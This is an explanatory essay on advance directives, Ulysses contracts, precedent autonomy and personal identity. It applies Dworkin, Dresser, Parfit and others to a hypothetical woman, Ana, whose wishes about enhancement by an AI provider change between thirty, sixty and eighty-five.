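# Whose refusal counts: advance directives, Ulysses contracts and changing wishes about enhancement

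## What is the problem when a person's wishes about enhancement change?

Human enhancement goes beyond treating disease and raises a person's abilities above what they would otherwise be. Examples would include a drug that sharpens a healthy memory and an implant that lets someone hear pitches outside the human range. A person may refuse enhancement at thirty and want it at sixty, or the reverse. An AI that can provide enhancement and is instructed to respect the person's wishes must then work out which wishes count, without guidance from its instructions.

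Medicine has faced a similar problem for decades. People write down how doctors should treat them later, then fall ill in ways that change what they seem to want. Most of the evidence and vocabulary, and many of the arguments, come from medicine.

### The terms

The literature on enhancement mostly discusses biomedical means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised 2025) says the term is standardly used for interventions that improve human form or functioning "beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health". By that definition, whether a technology counts as an enhancement depends on how it is used. For example, surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for one who just wants an advantage in a race.

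A standing refusal is a recorded refusal of enhancement that a person intends to remain in force until they revoke it or it lapses. The closest equivalent in medicine is the advance directive, a set of instructions that someone gives while able to decide, for others to follow when that person no longer can. Some directives only name a decision-maker, while others, often called living wills, set out what the decisions should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives examples of both refusing treatment and requesting it. One patient wants no life-prolonging treatment in a persistent vegetative state, and another, a self-described fighter, wants doctors never to stop. Revocation is the act of cancelling one's own earlier directive.

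Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it has to be made. In England and Wales, the first part of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, *Persons who lack capacity*, says that a person is unable to decide if they cannot understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a choice. Philosophers usually add appreciation, meaning that the person must believe the facts apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives the example of an elderly woman whose surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet. She can repeat what they have told her but still talks about what she will do once her feet have healed.

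Assessors judge capacity separately for each decision, so a patient may be able to choose where to live but unable to choose between two operations. Each judgment is yes or no, because somebody must have the final say. Neither a diagnosis nor an unpopular choice proves incapacity. By the same reasoning, a change of mind doesn't prove it either, even one that breaks sharply with the person's earlier beliefs.

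A Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, is a person's instruction that others follow her present decision even if she later objects. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore his pleas. When he hears the song, he struggles to get free, but the crew keep him bound until the ship has passed.

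The modern Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, comes from psychiatry. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* reports that advocates have promoted it since the 1970s for people with severe episodic illness. The patient tells clinicians in advance to overrule a refusal of treatment during a future episode. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it, so it leaves less room for second thoughts than an ordinary directive.

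Writers differ on how impaired the later person must be for a Ulysses contract to apply. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, an article on animal-to-human transplants, says that an expected period of impaired decision-making typically justifies these contracts, and rejects them for transplant recipients because the recipients expect no such period. Ryan Spellecy's definition, which *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* quotes, covers a later self who is merely unwilling as well as one who is unable. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* goes further and describes the contracts as usually meant for a time when the patient is most likely still legally competent.

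### Who decides in medicine

The ordinary rule is that an advance directive "never takes precedence over the contemporaneous wishes" of a patient with capacity, in the words of the American Medical Association's *Advance Directives*. Likewise, in English law, an advance refusal of treatment does not apply under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* while the person has the capacity to accept or refuse that treatment. The person can withdraw the refusal at any time while they have capacity, and need not do so in writing. Once they lose capacity, a valid and applicable refusal takes effect as if they had made it, with capacity, when the question of treatment arose.

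Only refusals have this binding force. Ruck Keene (2026) notes in *Advance Decisions* that nobody in England can use an advance decision to require a particular treatment. A written request still counts as evidence of past wishes when others work out what would be best for the patient. The official code of practice bases this limit on clinical judgement, so no patient can insist, now or in advance, on treatment that professionals consider unnecessary, futile or inappropriate. A request for enhancement has even less force, because where health care covers only treatment, patients have no claim on doctors for anything beyond it.

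This limit probably does not carry over to an AI. The clinician objects that the patient does not medically need what was requested, but that is true of every enhancement by definition. An AI instructed to respect a person's wishes would need another reason to give a recorded "no" more weight than a recorded "yes".

When a patient cannot decide, a surrogate must, and the orthodox view in law and medical ethics sets three standards for the surrogate to apply in a fixed order. The surrogate first follows any substantive advance directive. If there is none, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, which means working out what the patient would have decided if able. The American Medical Association tells doctors to help surrogates do this from the patient's documented preferences, views about how life should be lived, life story, and attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures.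 The surrogate turns to the patient's best interests only if nobody knows the patient's values or can reasonably infer them, and then considers the suffering an intervention brings, its likely benefit, any impairment it may cause, and the quality of life as the patient experiences it.

The order is based on putting respect for autonomy ahead of doing people good. The argument is that if doctors must defer to a patient's choice while she can make one, they should defer to the closest available substitute when she no longer can. Philosophers call the underlying claim precedent autonomy, meaning that people have a right to have the decisions they made while competent govern what happens to them after they lose competence.

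The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on advance directives identifies a weakness in this approach, which lawyers first developed for patients who had lost consciousness. A patient in a persistent vegetative state has no new wishes or pleasures that could conflict with the old instructions, but a patient with dementia may have plenty. She may have written that she would find such a life degrading, and now enjoy the garden, music and her family's visits. Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagree about whether the directive should still be followed, with Dworkin defending it.

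### Ana

In a hypothetical case, Ana is thirty, healthy and competent when she records a standing refusal: "never enhance my mind, even if I later ask."

In case one, Ana is sixty, still competent, and asks for enhancement. Under the ordinary rule, her request prevails. Her old refusal is at most a reason to ask her about it, and by asking for enhancement she has arguably revoked it already. But at thirty she foresaw this request and wrote the last five words to defeat it. She may have feared that fashion, or pressure at work, would wear her down. Her refusal is therefore also a Ulysses contract, but it lacks the usual justification, since her change of mind isn't due to illness or passing madness. The ordinary rule assumes that nobody can bind a competent later self in this way, but whether that is right is a question about the ethics of self-binding.

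In case two she is eighty-five, has dementia and is content. She never revoked her refusal and is no longer competent to do so. Someone offers a treatment that would restore her lost abilities and then raise them further, and she reaches for it. The orthodox order of priority puts the directive first, so apparently she should not get the treatment.

The directive forbids enhancement, though, and part of what is on offer is treatment for a disease. If the treatment came in stages, an AI could stop as soon as Ana regained her capacity and ask her, and the ordinary rule would apply to her answer. The case is harder if a single step both treats the disease and enhances her. Even with stages, the boundary between treatment and enhancement is unclear. On one common account, health means functioning as well as people of one's own age and sex typically do. By that standard, giving a woman of eighty-five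 the memory she had at sixty might already be enhancement.

It is also unclear whether her reaching expresses a wish to have her mind back or only an interest in a bright object held out by a friendly person. Because she lacks capacity, the final decision is not hers, but her present wishes still matter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on capacity stresses, what people care about matters a great deal to how well their lives go, even when they cannot decide for themselves.

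Case three reverses the second. Ana had asked in advance to be enhanced, but at eighty-five, with dementia, she pushes the treatment away. Under the orthodox order, the document again takes priority, which this time means enhancing her. In England, however, her request would not be binding and would be only one consideration among several.

In the two dementia cases, always following the document means no enhancement in case two and enhancement in case three, while always following the present Ana reverses both results. A reader who sides with the present Ana in case two and with the document in case three has chosen enhancement both times, and may be responding to the merits of enhancement more than to whose wishes count.

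Picking "no" both times is easier to defend, because following the document in case two only requires others to withhold something, while in case three it requires them to impose a procedure on a frightened or unwilling woman. As with any forced treatment, the procedure may not work without her cooperation, and she may lose trust in the people who look after her. Those would be reasons for caution about force even if the document had more authority than her present wishes.

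### Where dementia is a poor guide

Dementia is a reasonably good comparison for cases two and three but a poor one for case one. Many defences of the earlier self, meaning the same human being at an earlier time with different wishes, start from what the later self has lost. In the dementia case, the argument is that the younger woman's superior ability to reason and act on her convictions gives her authority over the older woman, who can no longer do either. Ana has not lost these abilities at sixty. She may be as able as she was at thirty, and she has thirty more years of experience. If superior ability did confer authority, the enhanced Ana would have the strongest claim, and every enhancement that worked would be justified afterwards by the abilities it produced.

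The risks also differ from those in the standard example from the dementia literature. There, the directive refuses life-sustaining treatment, so obeying it can't be undone, while treatment can still be stopped later. With enhancement, refusal is usually the reversible choice. Ana can reverse a refusal next year, but some enhancements might be impossible to undo.

Some theorists of capacity hold that the ability required for a decision should rise with the harm a mistake would do. In hospitals, that usually means a stricter test for refusing a safe and beneficial treatment than for accepting it. For an irreversible enhancement, the same reasoning would require a stricter test for accepting than for refusing. Critics reply that a person's abilities do not change with the stakes, and that a patient competent to decide about a treatment should be free to accept or refuse it.

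Waiting also has drawbacks. In *Destiny and Desire*, an essay on enhancement far beyond present human limits, Blackford (2021) observes that people function near the peak of their powers for only a couple of decades before a long decline. An enhancement that would have given Ana thirty good years at sixty may give her five at eighty-five. Delay keeps the choice open only while she is alive and competent to make it, and by eighty-five she can no longer cancel a refusal that she could have cancelled with a sentence at sixty.

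Another difference from dementia is that enhancement would be a choice, so people could ask afterwards whether it was the right one. Dementia also changes what a person values, but nobody chooses it. Blackford argues that a radical enhancement would alter the values by which the person later judged it. He takes the problem from the philosopher L. A. Paul, who asks whether someone facing such a choice should care most about her preferences now or afterwards. If Ana accepts enhancement and is glad of it, her gladness is weak evidence that she chose well, since the procedure helped to produce it. If she is never enhanced and is content, her contentment is not much better evidence, because she has nothing to compare it with.

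Blackford does not think this should stop anyone from deciding. People become parents, soldiers and doctors knowing that the experience will change what they care about, and their present values generally include some openness to that. He thinks radical enhancement is different because nobody has yet been through it, so there is no one to watch or ask. At thirty, Ana refused something she could not picture, and at sixty she may be asking for something she can picture only a little better. Neither fact counts against her capacity. Psychologists have found that most people are poor at predicting how future states will feel, so a capacity test that required accurate predictions would disqualify nearly everybody.

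He recommends proceeding through moderate enhancements, reassessing and deciding again after each. This would help Ana at sixty, since she can learn something about the next step from a small one, which is probably also easier to reverse. It does less to address the change in values, because each step may also slightly shift the standard by which she judges whether to take another.

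## Should earlier wishes govern someone who can no longer reconsider them?

In cases two and three Ana is eighty-five, has dementia and can no longer reconsider what she decided when she was younger. Philosophers have argued about patients in her position since the 1980s, often using the example of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. Margo painted the same picture every day, read through her mystery novel in what looked like random order and did not seem to remember anyone's name. Firlik described her as one of the happiest people he had ever known, which he had not expected of someone living such a life.

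The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin retold Firlik's account in *Life's Dominion* (1993) and asked readers to imagine that Margo, years earlier, had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she ever developed dementia. If she now falls ill with something curable, her doctors must either ignore the directive or let a woman die who is plainly enjoying her life, as Carter (2022) explains in *Advance Directives: The Principle of Determining Authenticity*. Dworkin thought they should let her die, both because respect for her autonomy required it and because it was best for her.

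### Dworkin's two arguments

Dworkin had published the argument from autonomy seven years before the book, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). He asks why anyone should respect a choice that seems bad for the person making it. One answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests better than others do. He rejects it because we also respect choices that people don't believe are in their interests. Many smokers would prefer not to smoke, and a patient may turn down treatment he knows he needs so that somebody else can have it. Dworkin instead proposes the integrity view, that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own character and convictions. This view protects everyone who has that capacity, including those who largely waste it.

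The argument then runs as follows:

1. Respect for autonomy protects a person's general capacity to direct a whole life by values of her own.
2. A person with serious dementia has lost that capacity, so autonomy gives others no reason to follow her present choices.
3. While she still had the capacity, she decided how others should treat her if she became demented. This was a judgment about the shape of her whole life, which is the kind of judgment that autonomy protects.
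4. Only a new decision, made with the same capacity, can cancel the earlier one, and she has not made one.
5. Respect for her autonomy therefore requires others to follow the earlier decision, even against what she wants now.

The capacity Dworkin means in these premises is an overall ability to see particular choices as parts of a life. It is broader than decision-making capacity, which clinicians assess one decision at a time. A person with mild dementia whose choices are fairly stable and in character still has the overall ability. A patient who wants something quite different in each lucid spell lacks it even while lucid, because it is an ability to give structure to a life over time.

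Most of the dispute is about premise 4, which Dworkin defends with the example of a Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids blood transfusions. The man signs a document refusing transfusions even if, out of weakness, he later asks for one. Then he needs blood to survive and pleads for it. Dworkin thinks that respect for autonomy does not require anyone to hold the man to the document. The reason might be that only present wishes ever count, or that the plea is a fresh decision by a man who is still in charge of his life.

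Dworkin changes the story to find out which. This time the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged the man, who demands blood. Everyone is confident that if he gets it he will recover his senses and be appalled. Dworkin believes that a transfusion would violate the man's autonomy, even though he wants it. The man cannot make a fresh decision, so his last competent decision stands. His future regret alone cannot be the reason, because Dworkin would give blood to a sane Witness, who can make a fresh decision, if he pleaded for it and was certain to regret it the next day.

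Dworkin admits that the conclusion is austere and that many people would be outraged to see doctors refuse a patient who pleads to live. He allows that there may be good reasons to grant the plea, but says that doing so violates the patient's autonomy. He also limits the argument to decisions the patient actually made with her present circumstances in mind, so it is not enough that a refusal would fit her character. In this respect, precedent autonomy is narrower than substituted judgment, in which a surrogate may reconstruct a decision that the patient never made.

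In 1986 Dworkin left open whether acting for a demented patient's good means making the rest of her life pleasant or making her life better as a whole. He answered in *Life's Dominion* by distinguishing two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in having good experiences and avoiding bad ones. Critical interests are interests in one's life going well by one's own convictions, whether or not one feels it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent's interest in a child's success. With this distinction, Dworkin could argue that the directive is also good for Margo:

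1. Critical interests matter more than experiential interests to how well a person's life goes.
2. Events can satisfy or defeat a critical interest even if the person no longer understands it.
3. Margo can no longer form a view of what would make her life successful as a whole, so the last view she formed still defines her critical interests.
4. According to that view, living on with dementia makes her life worse.
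5. Following the directive is therefore best for her, even though it costs her time that she would have enjoyed.

If both arguments succeed, nobody has to choose between Margo's autonomy and her good. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, rejects this reconciliation and defends the older view that respect for autonomy may favour the directive while beneficence favours keeping the patient alive, but takes no position on which should take priority. Someone who accepts only Dworkin's argument from autonomy would have to admit that obeying the directive may be bad for Margo.

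### Dresser's objections

People judge a future life by what makes their present life worth living. In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, Dresser (1986) observes that illness and injury often change those judgments. Unlike a competent patient, one who has lost competence cannot take this change into account in her next decision. The writer of a directive also cannot know what treatments will exist when it applies, or discuss the actual decision with her family and doctors. In a later lecture on dementia, which the University of Virginia School of Law reported as *Complete Autonomy Not the Solution for Dementia Patients*, Dresser asked whether people can imagine what they would want once they no longer have their present concerns.

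Stereotypes about dementia make the predictions worse. Vulliermet and Kenis (2024), in *That was just your life*, argue that popular accounts portray dementia as a monster and treat its most severe forms as typical, although its onset and course vary widely. A person who writes a directive with that picture in mind may be refusing a life she will never have.

This objection weakens the case for some directives more than others. Dworkin himself says that people are not the best judges of their interests in circumstances they have never experienced, so anyone who holds the evidentiary view will see little reason to follow a directive. Margo's happiness shows that she was mistaken if she refused treatment because she expected dementia to be miserable, but not if she refused because she would find the condition degrading however it felt. Most people probably have both kinds of reason, and a one-line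 directive does not show how much each one mattered.

Dresser's moral objection would hold even if people predicted perfectly. A patient who can no longer value having chosen for herself gains nothing when others honour her choice, and may suffer for it. It may be sad that some of her past interests went unfulfilled, but a surrogate's decision can affect only her present and future. Dresser also argued that the patient might no longer be the same person who wrote the directive. She returned to the harm to the patient in *Toward a Humane Death with Dementia*, a response to a proposal that people should be able to refuse ordinary food and water in advance, in case of severe dementia. She wrote that the burden of respecting autonomy in this way falls on a frail patient who has no idea why nobody offers her food any more.

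Dresser proposes replacing past preferences with a "present best interests" standard. Those deciding for the patient would learn how she experiences her life by asking her or, if she can't answer, by watching her closely. One system Dresser cites assesses pain from five behaviours: guarding, bracing, rubbing, grimacing and sighing. Dresser warns against attributing concerns about dignity or privacy to patients who can no longer have them, and against reading such concerns into behaviour that may have simpler causes.

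Following the philosopher Tom Regan, Dresser bases her standard not only on what the patient wants but also on what contributes to the patient's well-being, even if the patient does not prefer it. She also holds that patients have an interest in reaching a higher level of functioning where that is possible. This interest hardly affects Margo, who cannot recover, but it matters a good deal to Ana.

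Dresser does accept that a competent person has an interest in directing their later care, and that this interest can survive the loss of competence. She gives it less weight than the interest in making decisions about the present, and wants courts to weigh it openly against the patient's welfare. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, her direct reply to Dworkin, Dresser (1995) argues only that directives to hasten death should sometimes give way when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

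### Can a past interest still be satisfied?

Dworkin responds to the claim that decisions affect only the present and future by arguing that some past interests can still be satisfied now. He agrees that past experiential interests cannot. For example, there is no point in giving dolls to a woman who loved them as a child if she would no longer enjoy them. But critical interests can, and the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a sailor who wants his wooden boat preserved. It makes sense for others to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* defends the same side, arguing that the length of a life can harm it whether or not there is suffering at any particular time.

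Since Dresser also thinks that a competent person's interest in her later care can outlast her competence, the two sides differ mainly over how much that interest should count. The boat example does not help to settle this, because preserving the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, while following Margo's directive would deprive her of the rest of a life she enjoys. Dworkin also needs to claim that the interests people define for themselves while autonomous remain their most important ones for as long as they live. As Carter reports, Dresser objects that many people take life one day at a time and do not sharply separate their projects from their pleasures.

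Agnieszka Jaworska, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, suggests comparing what is at stake for the person at each time. She argues that a period of senility at the end of an otherwise successful life can do only limited damage to that life's overall story, while the present patient's interest in survival is vital and still active. She concludes that survival should usually prevail, and that a weak earlier preference for death, such as a mild wish to spare relatives some trouble, should certainly give way.

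The same comparison might favour Ana's refusal. An enhanced Ana could live for many active years, making decisions and perhaps changing what her life was about. If at thirty she regarded enhancement as a betrayal of who she was, those years would change the story of her life more than a quiet period of dementia would. Following her refusal also puts less at risk than following Margo's, since Ana stays alive and content without the treatment. But she would lose the chance to recover her mind, which is a much bigger loss than missing an enhancement while healthy.

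### What a person with dementia can still do

Dworkin's arguments depend on how much the patient has lost. Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, rejects his premises that patients with dementia can no longer generate critical interests and no longer have the capacity for autonomy. She points out that autonomy in Dworkin's sense combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them, and that Alzheimer's disease often damages the ability to act on values long before the ability to hold them. One of her examples is a patient who does not know what day it is, retains nothing new and gets lost on the way to the bathroom. This woman still wants to take part in research because she believes she ought to help other people.

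On Jaworska's view, such a patient's present values should govern her care, and her surrogates should help her act on them. Values differ from mere desires in three ways: people think they are right to hold their values, their self-worth is tied to them, and they believe that what they value matters apart from any experience it gives them. The research volunteer seems to meet this standard. It is less clear whether Margo does, because someone could paint every day simply for pleasure.

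Carter says a defender of Dworkin could reply that values altered by dementia are not genuine. Carter's example is a person on a powerful hallucinogen who expresses values sharply at odds with their usual character. Few people would want to be held to what they said in that state. But Carter thinks the reply requires too much consistency over a lifetime. At eighteen, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music. Hardly anyone would have integrity if it ruled out such ordinary changes, and if it allows them, a change due to dementia could also be part of a life with integrity.

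The philosopher Seana Shiffrin requires still less of the patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she holds that a key point of autonomy is to exercise one's own will by controlling one's experiences through one's own choices. In her view, a patient who can make choices and have preferences still exercises a will that deserves protection, even without settled values. Dworkin's defenders can agree that this control matters and still hold that expressing one's values matters far more. The two sides then disagree about whether a large difference in capacity justifies letting decisions made at one time of life govern another.

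Jongsma's *Losing Rather than Choosing* (2020) defends advance directives by looking at how the patient's values changed. An athlete who can no longer run after an accident may decide to stop valuing running and adopt other values. A person with dementia who seems to have dropped an old value did not choose what she forgot. Jongsma concludes that the values that remain should not take priority over those the person expressed before. With colleagues, Jongsma also distinguishes preferences, which rest on values developed over time, from passing wishes. She thinks people with dementia have wishes but are unlikely to form new preferences.

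Sergeant (2024), in *The problem of value change*, replies that people don't choose most of their values. They get them from parents, education and chance meetings, and others respect those values because the person affirms them. Sergeant's main example is Carl, a sixty-year-old schoolteacher who as a teenager helped care for his grandmother until she no longer recognised him. Carl tells his doctor that he wants no life-extending care if he ever reaches that stage. A few years later, a car crash destroys his memories of her illness. When someone reminds him of his instructions, he says that recognising his family no longer seems relevant to him. He did not choose to forget, but Sergeant thinks it is clear that his doctor should respect the new preference.

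In a second version, Carl forgets his grandmother because of Alzheimer's disease rather than a crash. He enjoys the birds, the newspaper and the company of fellow patients, and says that things are simpler now but that he has learned to enjoy what is left. Sergeant argues that if an unchosen loss did not discredit Carl's values after the crash, it does not discredit them in this case either.

The crash case shows that an unchosen cause is not enough to disqualify a new value, but Jongsma can reply that Carl is competent in that case and not in the dementia case. After the crash, Carl learns of his old instructions and rejects them. He may be doing just what the athlete did, who also chose his response to his injury but not the injury itself. In the dementia case, Carl enjoys his life without ever weighing the instructions against it. Sergeant anticipates this objection and answers that autonomy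 comes in degrees, since people can understand a decision, control it and plan around it to a greater or lesser extent. Even young children, who cannot decide for themselves, have a right to have others engage with their preferences. Such partial autonomy is a good reason to take Carl's present values seriously, though it does not show that they outweigh a decision he made with full autonomy.

Sergeant would have a surrogate work out what the patient would want now, given her present values, if she could decide. Once nobody can interpret those values, he would follow a directive only if it agrees with her present interests. Carter also relies on substituted judgment but asks which preferences the patient would deeply reject if she could reflect on them. Carter takes Margo's steady contentment to suggest that she would reject the directive rather than her present life.

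Under Carter's method, the reasons behind a directive also matter. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation both because she did not want to live with dementia any longer than necessary and because she did not want doctors to subject her frail body to a violent procedure that was unlikely to work. Her contentment undermines the first reason, but nothing suggests she has become less averse to pain. Carter would therefore still follow the refusal.

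### Ana at eighty-five

None of these writers discusses enhancing a person with dementia, so the verdicts below extend what they say about other treatments. Each verdict is on whether Ana should get a treatment that restores and enhances her in a single step, with no chance to stop halfway and ask her.

| View | Case two: she refused in advance and now reaches for it | Case three: she asked in advance and now pushes it away |
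|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | No, if at thirty she had dementia in mind | Yes, despite her resistance |
| Dresser | Yes, if she stands to gain more than she suffers | Yes, on the same condition |
| Jaworska | Yes, if it serves something she still values | No, if it threatens something she still values |
| Shiffrin | Yes, if reaching is a choice about the treatment | No |
| Jongsma | No | Yes |
| Sergeant | Yes, if her present values favour it | No, unless she is only frightened |
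| Carter | Depends on her reasons for refusing | Depends on whether her resistance is settled |

Dworkin and Jongsma give the older document the same authority in both cases, while Shiffrin defers to Ana's present choice. Dresser's standard may favour the treatment both times, because it is based on Ana's welfare rather than directly on what she wants. Recovering her mind would benefit her greatly, and she might be frightened for only an hour. But since the standard starts from her life as she now experiences it, Dresser might give little weight to abilities beyond those she has lost. Enhancement might also turn out to benefit only the person the treatment creates, which would make it hard to count as one of Ana's present interests.

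Dworkin's "no" in case two is open to question. Ana wrote "never enhance my mind, even if I later ask" when she was thirty and healthy. She foresaw that she might ask, but she may have imagined asking as a healthy woman giving in to fashion, not as a woman with dementia who could regain competence only through a treatment that would also enhance her mind. If so, she did not make the kind of decision that precedent autonomy requires. Her refusal would still be evidence about her critical interests, and her reasons for it would matter, as they do for Carter. A fear of pressure at work no longer applies at eighty-five, but a conviction that her mind should remain as nature made it might well still apply.

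In case three, Ana resists an enhancement she consented to earlier. Dworkin's argument implies that her resistance does not cancel that consent, and that going ahead would serve her critical interests if she saw enhancement as part of a good life. But his medical examples are refusals, which nobody has to carry out by force. One could accept everything he says about consent and still think her fear is a sufficient reason to stop. Shiffrin can go further, because she thinks autonomy protects the act of pushing the treatment away itself.

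Ana also differs from Margo in that she could recover. Carter sets aside what Margo would think without dementia because Margo will always have it. Ana is being offered recovery, so her case is closer to that of the deranged Witness, and her carers might ask whether she would endorse the treatment afterwards. Dworkin's discussion of the Witness suggests that her endorsement would not settle the matter. He takes the man's predicted regret only as confirmation that the man had not changed his mind while competent. By the same reasoning, a prediction that Ana would be grateful does not show that she had changed her mind while competent, particularly if the enhancement would help to produce the gratitude.

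### Ana at sixty

In case one, Dworkin's argument does not support overruling Ana, because her earlier decision governs only once she has lost the capacity to make a new one, and at sixty she is still competent. She is in almost the same position as the Witness who signed a document to override any later plea of his, then made that plea while in his right mind. Dworkin would grant the plea. The same holds even if Ana is giving in to temptation. In a note on weakness of will, Dworkin says that a person who fails to live up to their convictions at such a moment can still be exercising autonomy, and that it would be a serious mistake to confuse this failure with a loss of capacity.

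Dworkin's argument from critical interests does not support Ana's earlier refusal either. Margo's old view of a successful life still counts because she cannot form a new one. Ana is still able to form a new view, and her request suggests that she has done so.

In his 1986 article, Dworkin says that a patient has presumably lost the capacity for autonomy if his choices contradict one another or reflect no coherent character, and "perhaps" even if they are radically discontinuous with his earlier values. He is writing about patients with dementia, in whom a sudden break with earlier values may be a sign that the underlying ability has gone. The passage therefore doesn't show that Ana, who has reversed what may have been a central conviction, has lost that capacity. If a radical break with earlier values were enough in general, everyone who converts to a religion or loses their faith would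 lose their autonomy.

Dresser agrees about people like Ana at sixty, saying that those who remain competent can bring their changed ideas into their decisions. Jongsma's distinction gives the same result if Ana has reconsidered her refusal, because she has chosen her new values and not merely lost the old ones. Anyone who wants to hold Ana, at sixty, to her earlier refusal needs an argument that holds even when the person is competent.

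Ana's wishes at sixty also affect how others should treat her at eighty-five. Dworkin gives authority to a past decision only if the person did not change her mind while she was still in charge of her life. If Ana refused enhancement at thirty but asked for it at sixty, and the provider put her off until she developed dementia, precedent autonomy would no longer protect her refusal. An AI that kept the original document but no record of her later request would be enforcing a refusal she had withdrawn.

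## Is the later self still the person who refused?

Dworkin assumes that the woman who signed Margo's directive and the woman who now enjoys her painting are one person. Dresser questioned this in her 1986 article. If dementia has replaced the patient with a new person, the directive is one person's order about how to treat someone else, and she had no right to give it. According to *Descendants and Advance Directives*, two philosophers have since named this objection: Allen Buchanan called it the slavery argument, and David DeGrazia called it the someone-else problem.

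D'cruz (2021), in *Does Alice Live Here Anymore?*, notes that relatives of people with dementia often say they no longer recognise the person they live with. But "the same person" has two meanings, which Parfit (1984) illustrates with billiard balls in *Reasons and Persons*. Two white balls may be exactly alike (qualitatively identical) and still be two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is numerically the same ball. People who say that a man is "not the same person" since his accident usually mean that his character has changed, not that he has died and someone else has taken over his body.

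At sixty, Ana wants something she had rejected for life, so her character has changed in at least one respect. Whether she is numerically a different person is a separate question.

### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit's answer starts from direct psychological connections. One such connection holds when a person remembers an earlier experience, another when she carries out an earlier intention, and others when she still has a belief, desire or trait that she had before. He defines two relations:

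- Psychological connectedness is the holding of particular direct connections. There may be thousands of them between two times, or only one. Connectedness is strong if the number over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people.
- Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Strong connectedness cannot be what makes someone the same person over time, because identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not. Transitivity means that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Each day Parfit was strongly connected to himself the day before, but he had few memories of any particular day twenty years earlier and was not strongly connected to himself then, though he was still the same person. Parfit's psychological criterion therefore uses continuity, which is transitive. On this criterion, a later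 person is the earlier one if the two are continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched to produce two successors.

By this test, Ana at sixty is still the woman who refused, however much she has changed. Whether she still is at eighty-five is less certain. Dementia usually comes on slowly, so no single day need interrupt the continuity. But a person with few memories, beliefs and intentions left has few to carry into the next day, and in late dementia the number carried over might fall below half of what is normal.

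On the narrowest version of the criterion, only normal causes count. Parfit says that continuity of character would fail if abnormal interference, such as direct tampering with the brain, produced radical and unwanted changes. An enhancement that altered Ana's character would be tampering of this kind, but whether the changes were unwanted depends on whether we go by her earlier or later wishes. Parfit thinks the cause matters little. He argues that if artificial eyes gave a blind man the right visual experiences, this would be as good as seeing, whether or not we called it seeing.

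Parfit also doubts that every question about identity has an answer. In one of his examples, surgeons replace a man's cells with cells like Greta Garbo's, a few in the first case and all of them in the last. The man survives in the first case, but the person who wakes up in the last is a copy of Garbo. The claim that he has survived stops being true somewhere in between, but neighbouring cases differ by only a few cells, so any line would be arbitrary. Parfit compares the middle cases to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with some of the old members and the same rules. We could know everything that had happened and still have no answer to whether it was the same club. If identity can be indeterminate in this way, it is a poor basis for a directive's authority.

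### If authority fades

An argument based on degrees of connectedness avoids this problem. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) had already proposed that past commitments bind less as connectedness weakens. On this view, Ana's refusal can lose authority while she remains the same person.

To take an invented figure, suppose Ana loses 3% of her remaining connections to herself at thirty each year, so that the share left after *t* years is 0.97 to the power *t*. At sixty she would have about 40% of them. At eighty-five she would have 19% if she were healthy, or about 5% if dementia had destroyed three-quarters of what remained. An enhanced Ana might well live to 110, when only 9% would be left even without dementia. Nobody has measured such a rate, and a real one is unlikely to be constant, since people forget ordinary days quickly but may keep their temperament for life.

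Suppose first that a refusal loses authority in proportion to the connections lost since it was made. At sixty, Ana's refusal has 40% of its original force, and her competent request, which has full force, overrides it. The fading makes no difference here, because under the ordinary rule her request would override even a refusal she made yesterday. At eighty-five it does make a difference. A refusal with 5% of its force gives way to almost any benefit, so in case two Ana gets the treatment she reaches for. In case three her old request for enhancement is just as weak, and her resistance easily outweighs it. Proportional fading therefore favours the present Ana in both cases. But it counts every connection alike, so if a woman had thought enhancement wrong all her life, her refusal would still weaken because she had forgotten her schoolfriends and taken up gardening.

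With a threshold of one half, a refusal instead keeps its full force while at least half the connections remain, and then loses all of it. Ana's would lapse when she is fifty-two, even if nothing in particular happened to her that year, so it would have no force at sixty or eighty-five. With a threshold of 3%, it would have full force at both ages, though she could still revoke it at sixty. The choice of threshold therefore decides case two, and Parfit's theory doesn't specify one.

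In *The Impact of Personal Identity on Advance Directives*, Gligorov and Vitrano (2011) replace the question of identity with one of psychological similarity, asking whether the patient still holds the core values behind the directive. They say Margo remains the same woman but no longer cares about the independence that led her to refuse treatment, so her doctor may question the directive. For Ana, the test would be whether she still believes that people should leave their minds alone, and her lost memories of 1990s pop songs would be irrelevant.

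Gligorov and Vitrano's proposal runs into difficulty when a patient could recover. If the illness is temporary, they would uphold the directive even though the patient is, for now, quite unlike the person who wrote it, and they think others should try to restore her autonomy. They have in mind psychiatric patients, who use their directives to request the treatment that restores them. In case two, these recommendations conflict, because Ana's directive forbids the treatment that could restore her autonomy.

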